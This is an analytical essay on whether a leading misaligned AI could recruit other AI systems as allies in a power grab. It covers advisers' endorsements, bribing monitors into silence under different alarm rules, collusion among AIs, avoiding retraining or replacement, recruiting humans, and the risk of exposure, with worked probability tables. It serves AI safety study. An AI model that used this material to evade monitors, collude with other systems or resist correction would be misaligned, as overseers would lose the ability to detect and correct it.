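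The third adviser matters so much because one honest "unsafe" would nearly undo the other two advisers' endorsements. An adviser says "unsafe" 10% of the time when a proposal is safe and 70% of the time when it isn't, so a warning divides the odds that the proposal is safe by seven. After two endorsements and one warning, the human gives the proposal only a 24% chance of being safe. The last adviser to join could therefore ask the leader for a lot in return.

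Even slight suspicion makes the alliance much less useful. If the human thinks there is a 2% chance that the advisers are allied and would all say "safe" regardless, three endorsements leave the human's confidence that the proposal is safe just under the 80% threshold. If the human thinks the chance is 10%, that confidence is only 60%. But this suspicion also leads the human to reject some safe proposals that honest advisers unanimously endorsed.

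The advisers' honest mistakes may not be independent either, if similar training has given them the same faults. If all three honest advisers always made the same mistakes, an unsafe proposal would get three endorsements 30% of the time without any alliance. The leader would then have less need of allies, and a human who asked several models for advice would be less safe than if the models' mistakes were independent. At least half of the firms that pay for AI could consult both an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, but the spending data don't show whether they do, or how often both models are wrong about the same question.

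### How firmly do AI systems hold their positions?

People can take a position away from an AI, as the Pentagon did in 2026. Officials had planned to add Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil. But Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. Around the end of February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from all national security systems.

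A federal district judge called these actions "illegal and baseless" in August, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, former officials asked the court to reconsider, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

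In this dispute, two groups of humans disagreed about a contract, not about any misbehaviour by Claude. Any ally that a leader bargained with could lose its job in the same way, and the leader would then have to start again with whichever model took over the work.

Removal was also slow. More than six months after the order, the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A plan that needed an ally's position for only a few days could be over long before such a removal was complete. But this was a planned migration that had to keep the work going, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a government would act in an emergency. A government that believed a model was helping to seize power would probably cut it off first and deal with the disruption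 afterwards.

An ally also loses its position if its developer replaces it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at most a few months after GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT users mostly think of it as the same assistant when the model behind it changes, so the new model inherits their trust, but it has made no promise to the leading AI. An alliance meant to last for years would have to survive many such replacements.

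Another difficulty for the leader is that people are likely to watch the most useful positions most closely. Few people will check a model that drafts travel forms, because it can do little harm, but one that could launch missiles would face extensive tests and probably monitoring by other AI systems. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but warns that a war or an arms race could rush them into use. It suggests a remote off-switch that works even if the AI controlling a weapon doesn't cooperate. This would make the AI's position less valuable to a leader, because humans could end its control of the weapon at any moment.

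Many deployed systems may also have too little freedom to help with a long plan. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for signs of AI agents that work around the clock. If such agents were doing a growing share of the work, weekend use should have risen. But Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

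This is good evidence that independent agents don't already run most companies' work, but weaker evidence about how much freedom the agents have once an employee has started them. For example, an engineer may start a task on Monday morning and approve the result that afternoon without reading most of it. Total AI use also grew over the period, so use by independent agents could have grown too, but more slowly than the rest.

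Limited memory would affect some positions more than others. An assistant that forgets each conversation can't follow a plan over several months or keep track of what the leader owes it. Its users may still trust it, though, because they remember that its advice has been good. An adviser in the example above needs to say "safe" only once, at the right moment, but it would have to know then which proposal the leader wanted approved and why it should help. If it could not remember a bargain, the leader would have to contact it again or count on it to work this out.

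## Why would a leader care about the AIs that watch it?

A *monitor* is an AI system whose job is to check what another AI does and report problems to humans. An adviser can help the leader only by endorsing a proposal, but a monitor can help by doing nothing. If it discovers the leader's plan and doesn't report it, the plan can continue.

Developers give this job to AI because people cannot read everything that AI systems do. OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real session triggered the most severe alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, staff had to review at most about one session in 20,000.

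Developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another, alongside older kinds of security software, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). An alert can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's tests suggest that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute expected.

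The leader is by definition more capable than any other system, so any AI that monitors it is either a copy of the leader or weaker. Weaker monitors are also cheaper to run. If checking a task took as much compute as doing it, a developer that used its best model for both would need twice as many chips.

### Silence instead of help

The leader wants a monitor to stay silent, which takes no great ability, whereas it wants other allies to contribute something, such as chips, permissions or an endorsement. A monitor that runs on a thousandth of the leader's compute could end the leader's plan with one accurate report, even though it would add almost nothing to the leader's work. The leader might therefore value that monitor's silence more than the help of a far stronger system that has seen nothing.

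Staying silent is also easy for the monitor at the time. It doesn't have to send money or use any special access, and a human who later finds the overlooked evidence may think the monitor made an honest mistake. But the leader needs the silence to last. The payments model's part is over once it has sent the money, whereas a monitor that keeps quiet today could still report the plan next month.

The leader gains from a bargain only if the monitor would otherwise have reported something that mattered. A monitor that can't recognise the leader's plan will stay silent anyway. A report also can't stop the plan by itself, because people have to read it, believe it and know what to do next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superintelligence, raise this last problem in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their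 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### One report or several

How many monitors the leader must win over depends on how many reports it takes to raise the alarm. Suppose five monitors see the same evidence of the plan. If humans act on any single report, all five must stay silent, so each of them can block the plan. If humans act only when at least three monitors report, the leader needs silence from just three. With *n* monitors and an alarm that takes *k* reports, it needs

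silent monitors = n − k + 1

The difference is large. The table shows the leader's chance of avoiding an alarm if each of the five monitors decides independently.

| Chance that each monitor stays silent | No alarm, if one report is enough | No alarm, if it takes three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 94% |

A developer might still require several reports, because monitors make mistakes. If each monitor wrongly reports 1% of harmless tasks, and their mistakes are independent, a million harmless tasks would produce about 49,000 false alarms under the one-report rule and about 10 under the three-report rule. People facing 49,000 false alarms might soon stop reading them carefully, and the one-report rule would then protect them less than the table suggests.

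As with the models that approve orders, a monitor's bargaining power depends on how many reports the rule requires. When one is enough, even the weakest monitor can ask for a lot, but when it takes three, the leader can choose the three that want least. The leader still has to approach them, and any monitor it approaches might report it.

### Drexler's case that collusion can fail

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can arrange a group of AI systems so that a joint deception is likely to fail, even though each system might be untrustworthy. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect instead that any group of such systems would collude against humans. Drexler reprints the core of his argument from an earlier technical report and lists six conditions that help prevent collusion. The right-hand column applies them to a leader that wants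 its monitors to keep quiet.

| Condition | Why it makes silence harder to obtain |
|---|---|
| There are many systems | The leader has to win over more of them |
| The deception fails unless every system takes part | Silence from most of them is not enough |
| The systems have different histories and opposed objectives | An offer that suits one may not suit another, and a monitor that aims to find faults does well by finding them |
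| Information passes between them only through a few channels | The leader may have no way to make an offer or receive an answer |
| Each system makes single decisions and sees little of what the others do | Neither side can reward past silence or punish a report |
| The systems don't share knowledge of their situation | A monitor may not know who else has seen the evidence or whether they will report it |

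Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to create most of these conditions. Having several different systems propose answers and several others look for faults tends to give better results than using one system alone. In the arrangement he prefers, AI systems compete to suggest plans, humans choose between them, specialised agents carry them out, and other specialised systems check the work and report to humans. He argues that this is possible and practical, a more modest claim than that AIs in general won't collude.

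Research on human cartels supports several of his conditions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that collusion is easier when a few parties deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish cheats. It describes truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. These competitors coordinated their prices for a long time, so conflicting interests alone did not keep them honest. But one firm, MAN, exposed the whole cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

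Limiting communication may not be enough. Idowu and colleagues also describe a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs, each learning independently and without exchanging messages, came to charge more than they would have under competition. However, these programs set prices repeatedly and could respond to one another's past prices, whereas Drexler wants AIs to make single decisions and see little of what others do.

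### Could AIs coordinate by reasoning about each other?

Yudkowsky expects Drexler's approach to fail once AI systems are advanced enough. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They might not need to exchange messages, because they could reason about one another's code. In his example, one AI designs an advanced technology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI checking the design secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know the checker's goal, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain when it approves the design.

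The monitor in this example is very capable. Yudkowsky says that the need to verify the commitment rules out human-level intelligences, and his simpler version of the story also requires a superhuman checker. So the argument doesn't show that a leader could make such a deal with a much weaker monitor. It applies best when the leader and the monitor are close in ability and both far beyond humans.

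Even very capable AIs might find it hard to verify a promise. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, suggests that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or together build another AI to represent them both. Humans couldn't join such deals, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that this may not be so simple. An AI's values may not take the form of an explicit formula that it could merge with another's, and each AI may be unsure whether the other has shown it the code it actually runs. A weak monitor would have more trouble than most AIs in detecting false code.

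Drexler relies on different training and opposed objectives to set AIs against each other, and he assumes that humans can control the channels between them. Yudkowsky thinks different goals would affect how AIs divide the gains from cooperating but wouldn't stop them from cooperating. Limiting their channels wouldn't help much either if each AI can work out what the other would accept. Drexler's assumptions are more plausible for weaker monitors.

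Weaker AIs could still keep a bargain for more ordinary reasons. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). Every day, each of two AIs can steal a cookie worth 1 point. The other can step in, which earns it 1 point and costs the thief 2 points. It seems that neither would dare to steal. But if they expect to meet again, each can let the other steal for as long as the other does the same, and both earn 1 point a day. An AI that breaks this arrangement earns 2 points that day, from its own cookie and from stepping in, and nothing afterwards. If *p* is the chance each day that there will be another day, keeping the bargain pays when

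1 / (1 − p) > 2

which means that *p* must be above 50%. A monitor that checked the leader's work every day, and got something from the leader each time, would be in a similar position. One that judged a single case would not.

### When monitors are too alike

Drexler's argument also requires real differences between the monitors, which having many of them doesn't guarantee. Suppose each of the five monitors in the earlier example has a 50% chance of staying silent, but similar training leads them all to make the same choice. The leader then has a 50% chance of avoiding an alarm under either rule. If the monitors decided independently, that chance would be only 3% under the one-report rule.

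Developers could easily end up with monitors like this. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a company may prefer to monitor the leader with its own models, or in the extreme case with a copy of the leader, to avoid sending its most sensitive work to a competitor.

Monitors this similar might all miss the same problem, or they might share the leader's goals and keep quiet without being offered anything. Either way, the leader has less reason to bargain with them.

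### Can a monitor be an ally at all?

An ally has to know about the plan and want something in return for its silence. A narrow classifier, such as a program that gives each action a danger score, can't be an ally because it can't understand an offer or want a share of the gains.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use language models as monitors, and a general language model might understand an offer from the leader. To accept it, the monitor would also need goals that extend beyond its current task and a reason to believe that the leader would keep its promise. A model that only tries to judge the current case correctly has nothing to gain from a promise about the future.

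Christiano argues that common training methods should produce monitors of this second, short-sighted kind. These methods adjust a system towards whatever would have scored better on the cases it saw. If a monitor let a thief go in the hope of a later favour, a version that stepped in would have scored better on that case, so training would favour that version. The mathematical guarantee behind this argument covers only simple settings, not the training of neural networks. Christiano also allows that training might produce an AI with its own goals if that were the easiest way to do the task. If several AIs had long-term goals, he would expect them to work together towards some combination of those goals.

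His argument is also about training for the monitor's job, but a general model has usually had a lot of other training before a developer gives it that job, some of it on long tasks that reward planning ahead. The model could keep goals from that earlier training.

Yudkowsky and Soares pose a dilemma about AI monitors, which must be clever enough to understand what another AI is doing but not so clever that they might betray humans themselves. Whether such monitors can exist depends on whether AIs become able to recognise a plan before they can bargain over it. If they do, some monitors will be able to catch the leader but not join it. The range of such monitors probably narrows as the leader improves, because recognising a better-hidden plan takes a more capable monitor. If the lead were large enough, no monitor would recognise the plan, and the leader would not need to offer them anything.

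A developer can also use general models and a narrow classifier together as monitors. The leader might then persuade every general model to stay silent and still face a classifier it can't bargain with. If one report is enough to raise the alarm, the general models' silence helps the leader only when the classifier misses the plan too.

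## Could the leader get the same things without allies?

An ally is worth having only if the leader can't get the same help another way with fewer drawbacks. The leader could instead run more copies of itself, use helpers that don't know about the plan, recruit people, take or buy what it lacks, or wait until it is stronger. It could also drop the plan and bargain openly with humans.

### What an ally has to beat

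Carlsmith compares an AI's best forbidden option with its best permitted one. Which one the AI prefers depends on how much it likes the permitted option, wants the power it could gain, dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and dislikes trying and failing. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She wants the money, but she may also like her job, hate lying, fear prison, or not want to spend the rest of her life abroad under a false name. Any of these could be enough to stop her.

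For an AI, the comparison favours the forbidden option if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

where *p* is the chance of success, *S* is the value of success minus whatever the AI dislikes about getting there, *F* is the value of failure and *B* is the value of the best permitted option.

The leader could rebel alone or with an ally, and both are forbidden, so the joint plan has to be better than both the solo plan and the best permitted option. Suppose that controlling everything is worth 100 to the leader and failing is worth 0. Alone, it has a 20% chance of success, so trying is worth 20. An ally would raise the chance to 50% but take 40% of the gains, so the joint plan is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30. If the best permitted option is worth 40, the leader does better to cooperate with humans, whether or not it has an ally. If that option is worth 10, the leader would rebel even without the ally. The ally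 turns a system that would have cooperated into one that rebels only when the best permitted option is worth between 20 and 30.

A leader gains more from an ally when it has more to lose from failing. If failing is worth −20 instead of 0, trying alone is worth only 4 and the joint plan is worth 20. The ally becomes less useful as the leader's chance of succeeding alone rises, and in the original example it adds nothing once that chance reaches 30%.

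### More copies of itself

A copy that shares the leader's goals needs nothing in return for its help, because whatever the leader gains serves the copy's goals too. If the copy's job is to monitor the leader, it may not report what it finds, even if the leader offers it nothing. Copies may also hold useful positions already, because many firms pay for models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

However, copies don't come with chips, and they usually depend on one developer. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in first place, but Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it as unavailable within a week of its release, so even the best public model can suddenly go out of use. Planned retirements are slower. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, after which requests to it fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement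 dates for the Claude models they operate, so some copies may last longer there. But those are commercial timetables, and a cloud company would have little reason to keep running a model that its developer had called dangerous.

If people catch one copy of the leader working on a plan to take power, they also have an obvious reason to stop all the other copies, whereas an ally from another developer might keep running.

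### Helpers that don't know

An unwitting helper can't knowingly betray the leader, and it doesn't ask for a share of the gains. It may also have the position the leader needs. A purchasing agent that orders chips in response to a routine-looking request has the same permissions whether or not it knows what the chips are for.

A purchasing agent that doesn't know the leader's plan can undermine it when something unexpected happens. If an accountant asks about the order, the agent will answer honestly because it doesn't know there is a plan to protect. If the supplier offers a different chip, the agent may accept one that is useless to the leader. An ally could recognise both problems and deal with them.

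This matters more in a long plan. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of going well without any correction. A 10-step plan then has a 60% chance of going well throughout, but a 30-step plan has only a 21% chance. If partners who knew the plan could fix half of the problems, those chances would rise to 78% and 47%. So unwitting helpers may be enough for a short plan, but allies become more useful as the number of steps grows.

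An unwitting monitor is also a poor substitute for one that has agreed to stay silent. Without an agreement, a monitor stays silent only if it misses the evidence, and the leader can't rely on that every time.

### People who help

People can own data centres, sign contracts, command soldiers and decide whether to act on a monitor's report, none of which an AI can currently do on its own authority. One person in the right job could therefore meet any of the leader's needs. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists influencing employees and collaborating with spies among the ways an early misaligned AI might improve its prospects.

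A person who knows the whole plan has a strong reason to refuse, since they would probably lose control along with the rest of humanity. The leader might find it easier to recruit someone who believes the plan is their own, such as an official who wants AI to help him seize power. But the official expects to be in charge. He and the leader will eventually want different things, and until then the leader has to let him make some decisions.

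People are also slower than AI, because they sleep and take days to agree on things that two AI systems could settle in minutes. They may tell a friend, lose their nerve or report the leader in return for immunity. The leader also can't offer them an enforceable contract, because AIs are not legal persons, as Redwood Research points out. Human help is more useful for a few decisions that require legal authority than for a plan that needs thousands of quick actions.

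### Taking or buying

An AI that earned or stole enough money could rent chips without giving the seller any share of power, but it would have trouble renting enough of them. To go from 11% of the world's AI compute to 20%, a leader would need another 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. A few large companies own most of the chips, and they would notice a new customer of that size. The leader would also need a person or company to sign the contract on its behalf.

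A leader with a human front could also buy a position, for example by buying a firm that already supplies software to a government. But it can't buy several years of good work, and customers often reassess a supplier when its owner changes.

Taking over other systems might be quicker than bargaining with them. AI has become very good at finding the software flaws that make this possible, but defenders use it too. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of July 2026. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Once an owner fixes a flaw, the leader can no longer use it. If weaker AIs find most of the flaws first, a capability lead will help less with takeovers than the leader's test scores suggest. A leader that took over a monitor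 would silence it without a bargain, but a failed attempt would be evidence of misalignment, perhaps the first that people had seen.

### Waiting for a larger lead

If the leader expects to become more capable, it may prefer to wait until it can succeed alone and keep everything. But if it waits, another system may get the chance instead.

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several ways waiting could hurt an AI's chances of getting what it wants. Further training may change the AI's goal, so that a later version succeeds at something the present version doesn't want. The developer may also apply a new alignment technique or abandon the model for a better one. The post suggests that the AI would weigh how fast its goal decays against how fast its chance of success improves.

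Suppose the leader's chance of success is 10% today and rises by 5 percentage points a month. Each month, the leader also has a 15% chance of losing its opportunity for good, either because its developer retrains or replaces it or because a rival gets too far ahead.

| Months waited | Chance of success if it can still try | Chance that it can still try | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
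| 2 | 20% | 72% | 14% |
| 4 | 30% | 52% | 16% |
| 6 | 40% | 38% | 15% |

The best time for the leader to act is after four months, but there is a 48% chance that it will have lost its opportunity by then. An ally might offer to raise today's chance of success from 10% to 40% in return for half of the gains. If the leader values power in proportion to how much it gets, this offer is worth 20% of the total gains, which is better than waiting, provided the ally is trustworthy.

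On Epoch AI's index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A model's opportunity surely lasts longer than its top score, because a system one point behind on a test can do almost everything it could do the week before. Retirement takes longer too. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after its release. If a model did lose its opportunity whenever it lost the top score, a seven-week median would mean a risk of about 35% a month, and the leader in the example should act at once.

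Retirement may not be permanent either. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A leader might hope that somebody will run it again one day, but it can't do anything to make that happen while it is only a stored file.

A leader that expects to be replaced might rely on its successor to get what it wants. Redwood Research considers three ways this could happen. The successor might happen to have similar goals, it might reward the older model for its help, or the older model might influence its training. None of these looks reliable. An AI that wants power for itself gains nothing from a successor that is selfish in the same way. A reward depends on a system that can't agree to anything because it doesn't exist yet. And if the developers couldn't give the older model the goals they wanted, it is unclear why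 that model would do better with its successor, especially in secret.

Training might also leave the AI's goal unchanged, since a misaligned AI that behaves well to get through training creates no particular pressure to change what it wants. *Can the AI afford to wait?* replies that there is no particular pressure to preserve the goal either, so the goal could change by accident. Each version of the AI might also accept a slight change in its goal in exchange for greater ability, until the final version wants something the first would have fought to prevent.

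### Bargaining openly with humans

The most optimistic alternative is that the leader has no plot. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AIs with unwelcome goals will probably appear well before any AI could take over the world. People could modify such an AI or switch it off, so it would want some kind of freedom, which it might seek by escaping or asking for legal rights.

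Barnett proposes that people seriously consider granting AIs some of those rights, such as owning property and making contracts. He imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it has roughly human abilities and resorts to theft or fraud, people may well catch it and switch it off, and then it gets no more paperclips. If the law lets it earn money, it can buy them. He accepts that this won't work for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, but thinks few possible agents have goals like that.

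In terms of Carlsmith's test, Barnett's proposal raises the value of the best permitted option. It also changes what the leader needs, since an AI that trades openly can pay for compute and apply for positions. Such an AI has less to hide, so it has much less need for a monitor to stay silent.

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, gives another reason why an AI might leave human property alone even if it could easily take it. If AIs own property too, any of them could be the next victim once seizing property becomes normal. Amazon is far better at organising people and resources than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, but he is safe from it because both rely on the same system of property rights. A weaker AI that owns property would have reason to refuse an alliance against humans, since the leader could later use the same methods on it.

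The economics of war supports compromise up to a point. Simon Goldstein's argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) starts from the fact that fighting destroys some of what both sides want. If an AI has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of all resources, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original resources from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

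But Goldstein thinks several things could prevent a deal. The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 56% from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. Such disagreement is quite likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and no war of this kind has happened before. The balance of power may also change. If the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% next year, it will then expect 72% from fighting and have reason to abandon a deal that gave it half. Humans who foresee this may prefer to shut it down now. An off-switch is especially hard to bargain over, because the side that concedes it loses much of its power to enforce the rest of the deal.

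A critic replying to Barnett raises a different objection, that a negotiated solution can amount to extortion. If an AI could profit from causing a disaster, both sides may be better off when people pay it not to. Another AI can then make a larger demand. As AIs become stronger and need people less, humans would have less to offer and would get worse terms. Barnett answers that most people avoid such tactics because societies punish them effectively, and that cheating would spread if it worked. His answer seems right for an AI among many equals, but less convincing for a group of AIs strong enough to ignore the punishment.

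The leader may also want more than people would give it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values resources in proportion to how much it has. It would refrain from trying only if people offered it more than half of everything, and it might not believe such an offer. An AI that valued each additional share less than the last would accept much less. For instance, if the value it placed on resources grew with the square root of its share, a guaranteed quarter would be worth as much to it as a 50% chance of everything.

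Under present-day law, the leader has little reason to bargain with people, because it can't own what they promise it or go to court if they break the promise. Asking also reveals that it has its own goals, and its developer may then retrain it. Redwood Research notes that negotiating is riskier for the AI than for the people, who may learn its secrets while the AI forgets the conversation.

### How the substitutes compare

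| Substitute | Compute | Positions | Silence | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | Adds none | Wherever people already use the leader's model | Yes, if a copy is the monitor | Little, if the copies share its goals | The developer stops them all |
| Unwitting helpers | Some | Yes | Not reliably | Little control over what they do | Something unexpected happens |
| Human helpers | Yes, if they control chips | Yes, including legal authority | Sometimes | Time, and a share in decisions | They refuse, report it or want to be in charge |
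| Taking or buying | Yes | Some | Only by taking over the monitor | Money and visibility | Owners or defenders notice |
| Waiting | None at once | None at once | Less necessary if the lead grows large | Months or years of risk | A developer retrains or replaces it, or a rival overtakes it |
| Open bargaining | By agreement | By agreement | Less necessary | Less than total control, and openness about its goals | Either side doubts the other's promises |

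The leader can combine these substitutes, so an ally has to improve on the best combination, not just on each one alone. For example, copies of the leader could do most of the thinking while unwitting helpers placed the orders and one person signed the contracts. Such a combination is weakest at keeping monitors from other developers silent. The leader's copies don't hold those jobs, and a monitor that can't own anything has little use for money. If the leader can't hide its plan from these monitors or take them over, it may have no good substitute for an alliance with them.

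### Fast and slow progress

Rapid progress makes several of the substitutes worse. A leader with only weeks to act can't wait for a data centre or a change in the law, and human helpers may be too slow to keep up. Open bargaining also becomes harder. Goldstein argues that sudden shifts in power are among the most dangerous, because the weaker side has little time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach a settlement. Rapid progress would also make other AIs' existing chips and jobs more valuable, since they are available immediately. But if the leader's own capabilities are growing this fast, it may soon not need anyone's help. Waiting a few more weeks could then be better than any alliance, provided the leader keeps its goals as it improves.

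Slow progress gives the leader time to earn money and gain people's trust, and it lets the terms of a bargain change gradually as power shifts. Assadi acknowledges that the case for property rights depends on slow progress, because AIs need time to become part of the human economy before they can do without it. Slow progress also makes a long secret plan harder, since both the leader and its allies face more rounds of retraining and replacement before the leader is ready.

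Assadi gives only a 5–10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. The estimate depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress accelerates. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that this has been true of AI recently, but expects a shortage of chips and new data to slow progress once AI has to improve through software alone.

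Some evidence suggests that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. But companies were still adding chips during that time, so this growth is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve without more of them. METR provided more relevant evidence ten months after Assadi last edited the essay, when it found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

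## How fast does the risk of exposure grow with each ally?

Every AI that a leading AI tries to recruit learns of the leader's plan, whether or not it agrees to help. The plan is exposed if humans find out about it. They might learn of it from an ally, from an AI that refused to help, or from a record of the messages.

### The recruiter's problem

The leader has to make its offer before it knows the answer, and an AI that refuses has still heard the offer and gains nothing from keeping it secret. Every AI the leader approaches is therefore a risk, not just those that join. Human criminals have the same problem. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes a paper on accounting fraud by Dai and Handley-Schachler, who observe that conspiracies are easier to detect partly because someone the conspirators merely approached may report them. A vague offer would reveal less, but an AI that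 can't tell what the leader wants has little reason to accept.

Let *p* be the chance that an AI exposes the plan at some point after the leader approaches it. If *n* AIs decide independently, each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the chance of exposure is 10% with one contact, 19% with two, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The first contact adds 10 percentage points and the tenth adds only about 4, but each reduces the leader's remaining chance of secrecy by the same proportion, 10%.

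### How many allies are worth the risk?

An extra ally has to raise the plan's chance of success enough to make up for that loss. The table illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers, assuming that every AI the leader approaches joins, that each decides independently whether to expose the plan, and that any exposure ruins it.

| Allies | Chance of success if the plan stays secret | Overall chance, p = 10% | Overall chance, p = 30% | Overall chance, p = 70% |
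|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | **10.0%** |
| 1 | 25% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 37% | 30.0% | **18.1%** | 3.3% |
| 3 | 46% | 33.5% | 15.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 52% | **34.1%** | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 56% | 33.1% | 9.4% | 0.1% |

The leader does best with four allies if *p* is 10%, with two if *p* is 30%, and alone if *p* is 70%.

The same numbers give the highest risk worth taking for each new ally. If S₀ is the chance of success without the new ally and S₁ is the chance with it, both assuming secrecy, the ally is worth having when

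p < 1 − S₀ / S₁

The first ally is worth having at any risk below 60%, because it more than doubles the chance of success. The limit falls to 32% for the second ally, 20% for the third, 12% for the fourth and 7% for the fifth. A leader could therefore gain from one quite unreliable ally, but a fifth ally would have to be very reliable. The leader would also stop adding allies sooner if they wanted a share of the gains. If each took a tenth, the leader would do better with two allies than with four, even at *p* = 10%.

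Refusals make recruitment riskier. Say each AI has a 30% chance of joining, a 10% chance of exposing the plan, and a 60% chance of refusing and staying silent. The leader keeps asking until an AI joins or exposes it. Quiet refusals only prolong the search, so the chance that exposure comes first is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. At that risk per ally, the best number of allies falls from four to two, and the overall chance of success falls from 34% to 21%. To recruit those two, the leader would have to approach five AIs on average, leaving three that know about the plan but have no share in it. It might also run out of candidates, since only a few developers run AI on a very large scale.

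Exposure may not always ruin the plan, because people might not believe the AI that reports it. If they acted on only half of all reports, a 30% risk would in effect be 15%. The leader would then do best with three allies and have a 28% chance of success. But a second report would probably make people take the first more seriously, so the leader couldn't count on the risk being halved for every ally.

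### When similar AIs make the same choice

The formula assumes that each AI decides independently, but potential allies with similar training might all make the same choice, just as similar monitors might. The table compares the two cases for five AIs that each have a 30% chance of reporting the leader.

| | They decide independently | They all make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports | 1.5 | 1.5 |
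| Chance that nobody reports | 17% | 70% |
| Chance that all five report | 0.2% | 30% |

The average risk per AI is the same in both columns, but secrecy is four times as likely when the AIs choose alike. One report is enough to expose the plan, so if all five AIs report, the other four reports do the leader no further harm. When the AIs either all report or all stay silent, more of the reports are redundant in this way.

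Correlation between the allies' choices could reverse the leader's decision. In the ally example with *p* = 30%, five allies that always chose alike would give the leader a 39% chance of success, compared with 9% for five independent ones. Even at *p* = 70%, where independent allies make things worse, five that always chose alike would raise its chance from 10% to 17%. With such allies, all the risk lies in the first contact, because if that AI keeps the secret, the others will too.

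Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between. For example, there might be a 50% chance that something in their shared training settles all their choices at once, and otherwise they decide independently. At *p* = 30%, the leader would then do best with four allies and have a 24% chance of success.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced AIs to be much alike, especially in how well aligned they are. Training a leading system costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies or adapted versions of an existing one. A competitor that trains its own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which may pass on its faults. Hubinger concludes that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side. Misaligned systems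 could coordinate easily, and people might get no warning, because a system that expected its replacement to share its goals would have no need to act too early.

If Hubinger is right, the average risk would change too. A leader that knows it is misaligned has evidence that similar systems are also misaligned, which would make them less likely to report the leader out of loyalty to humans. They might still report it for a reward.

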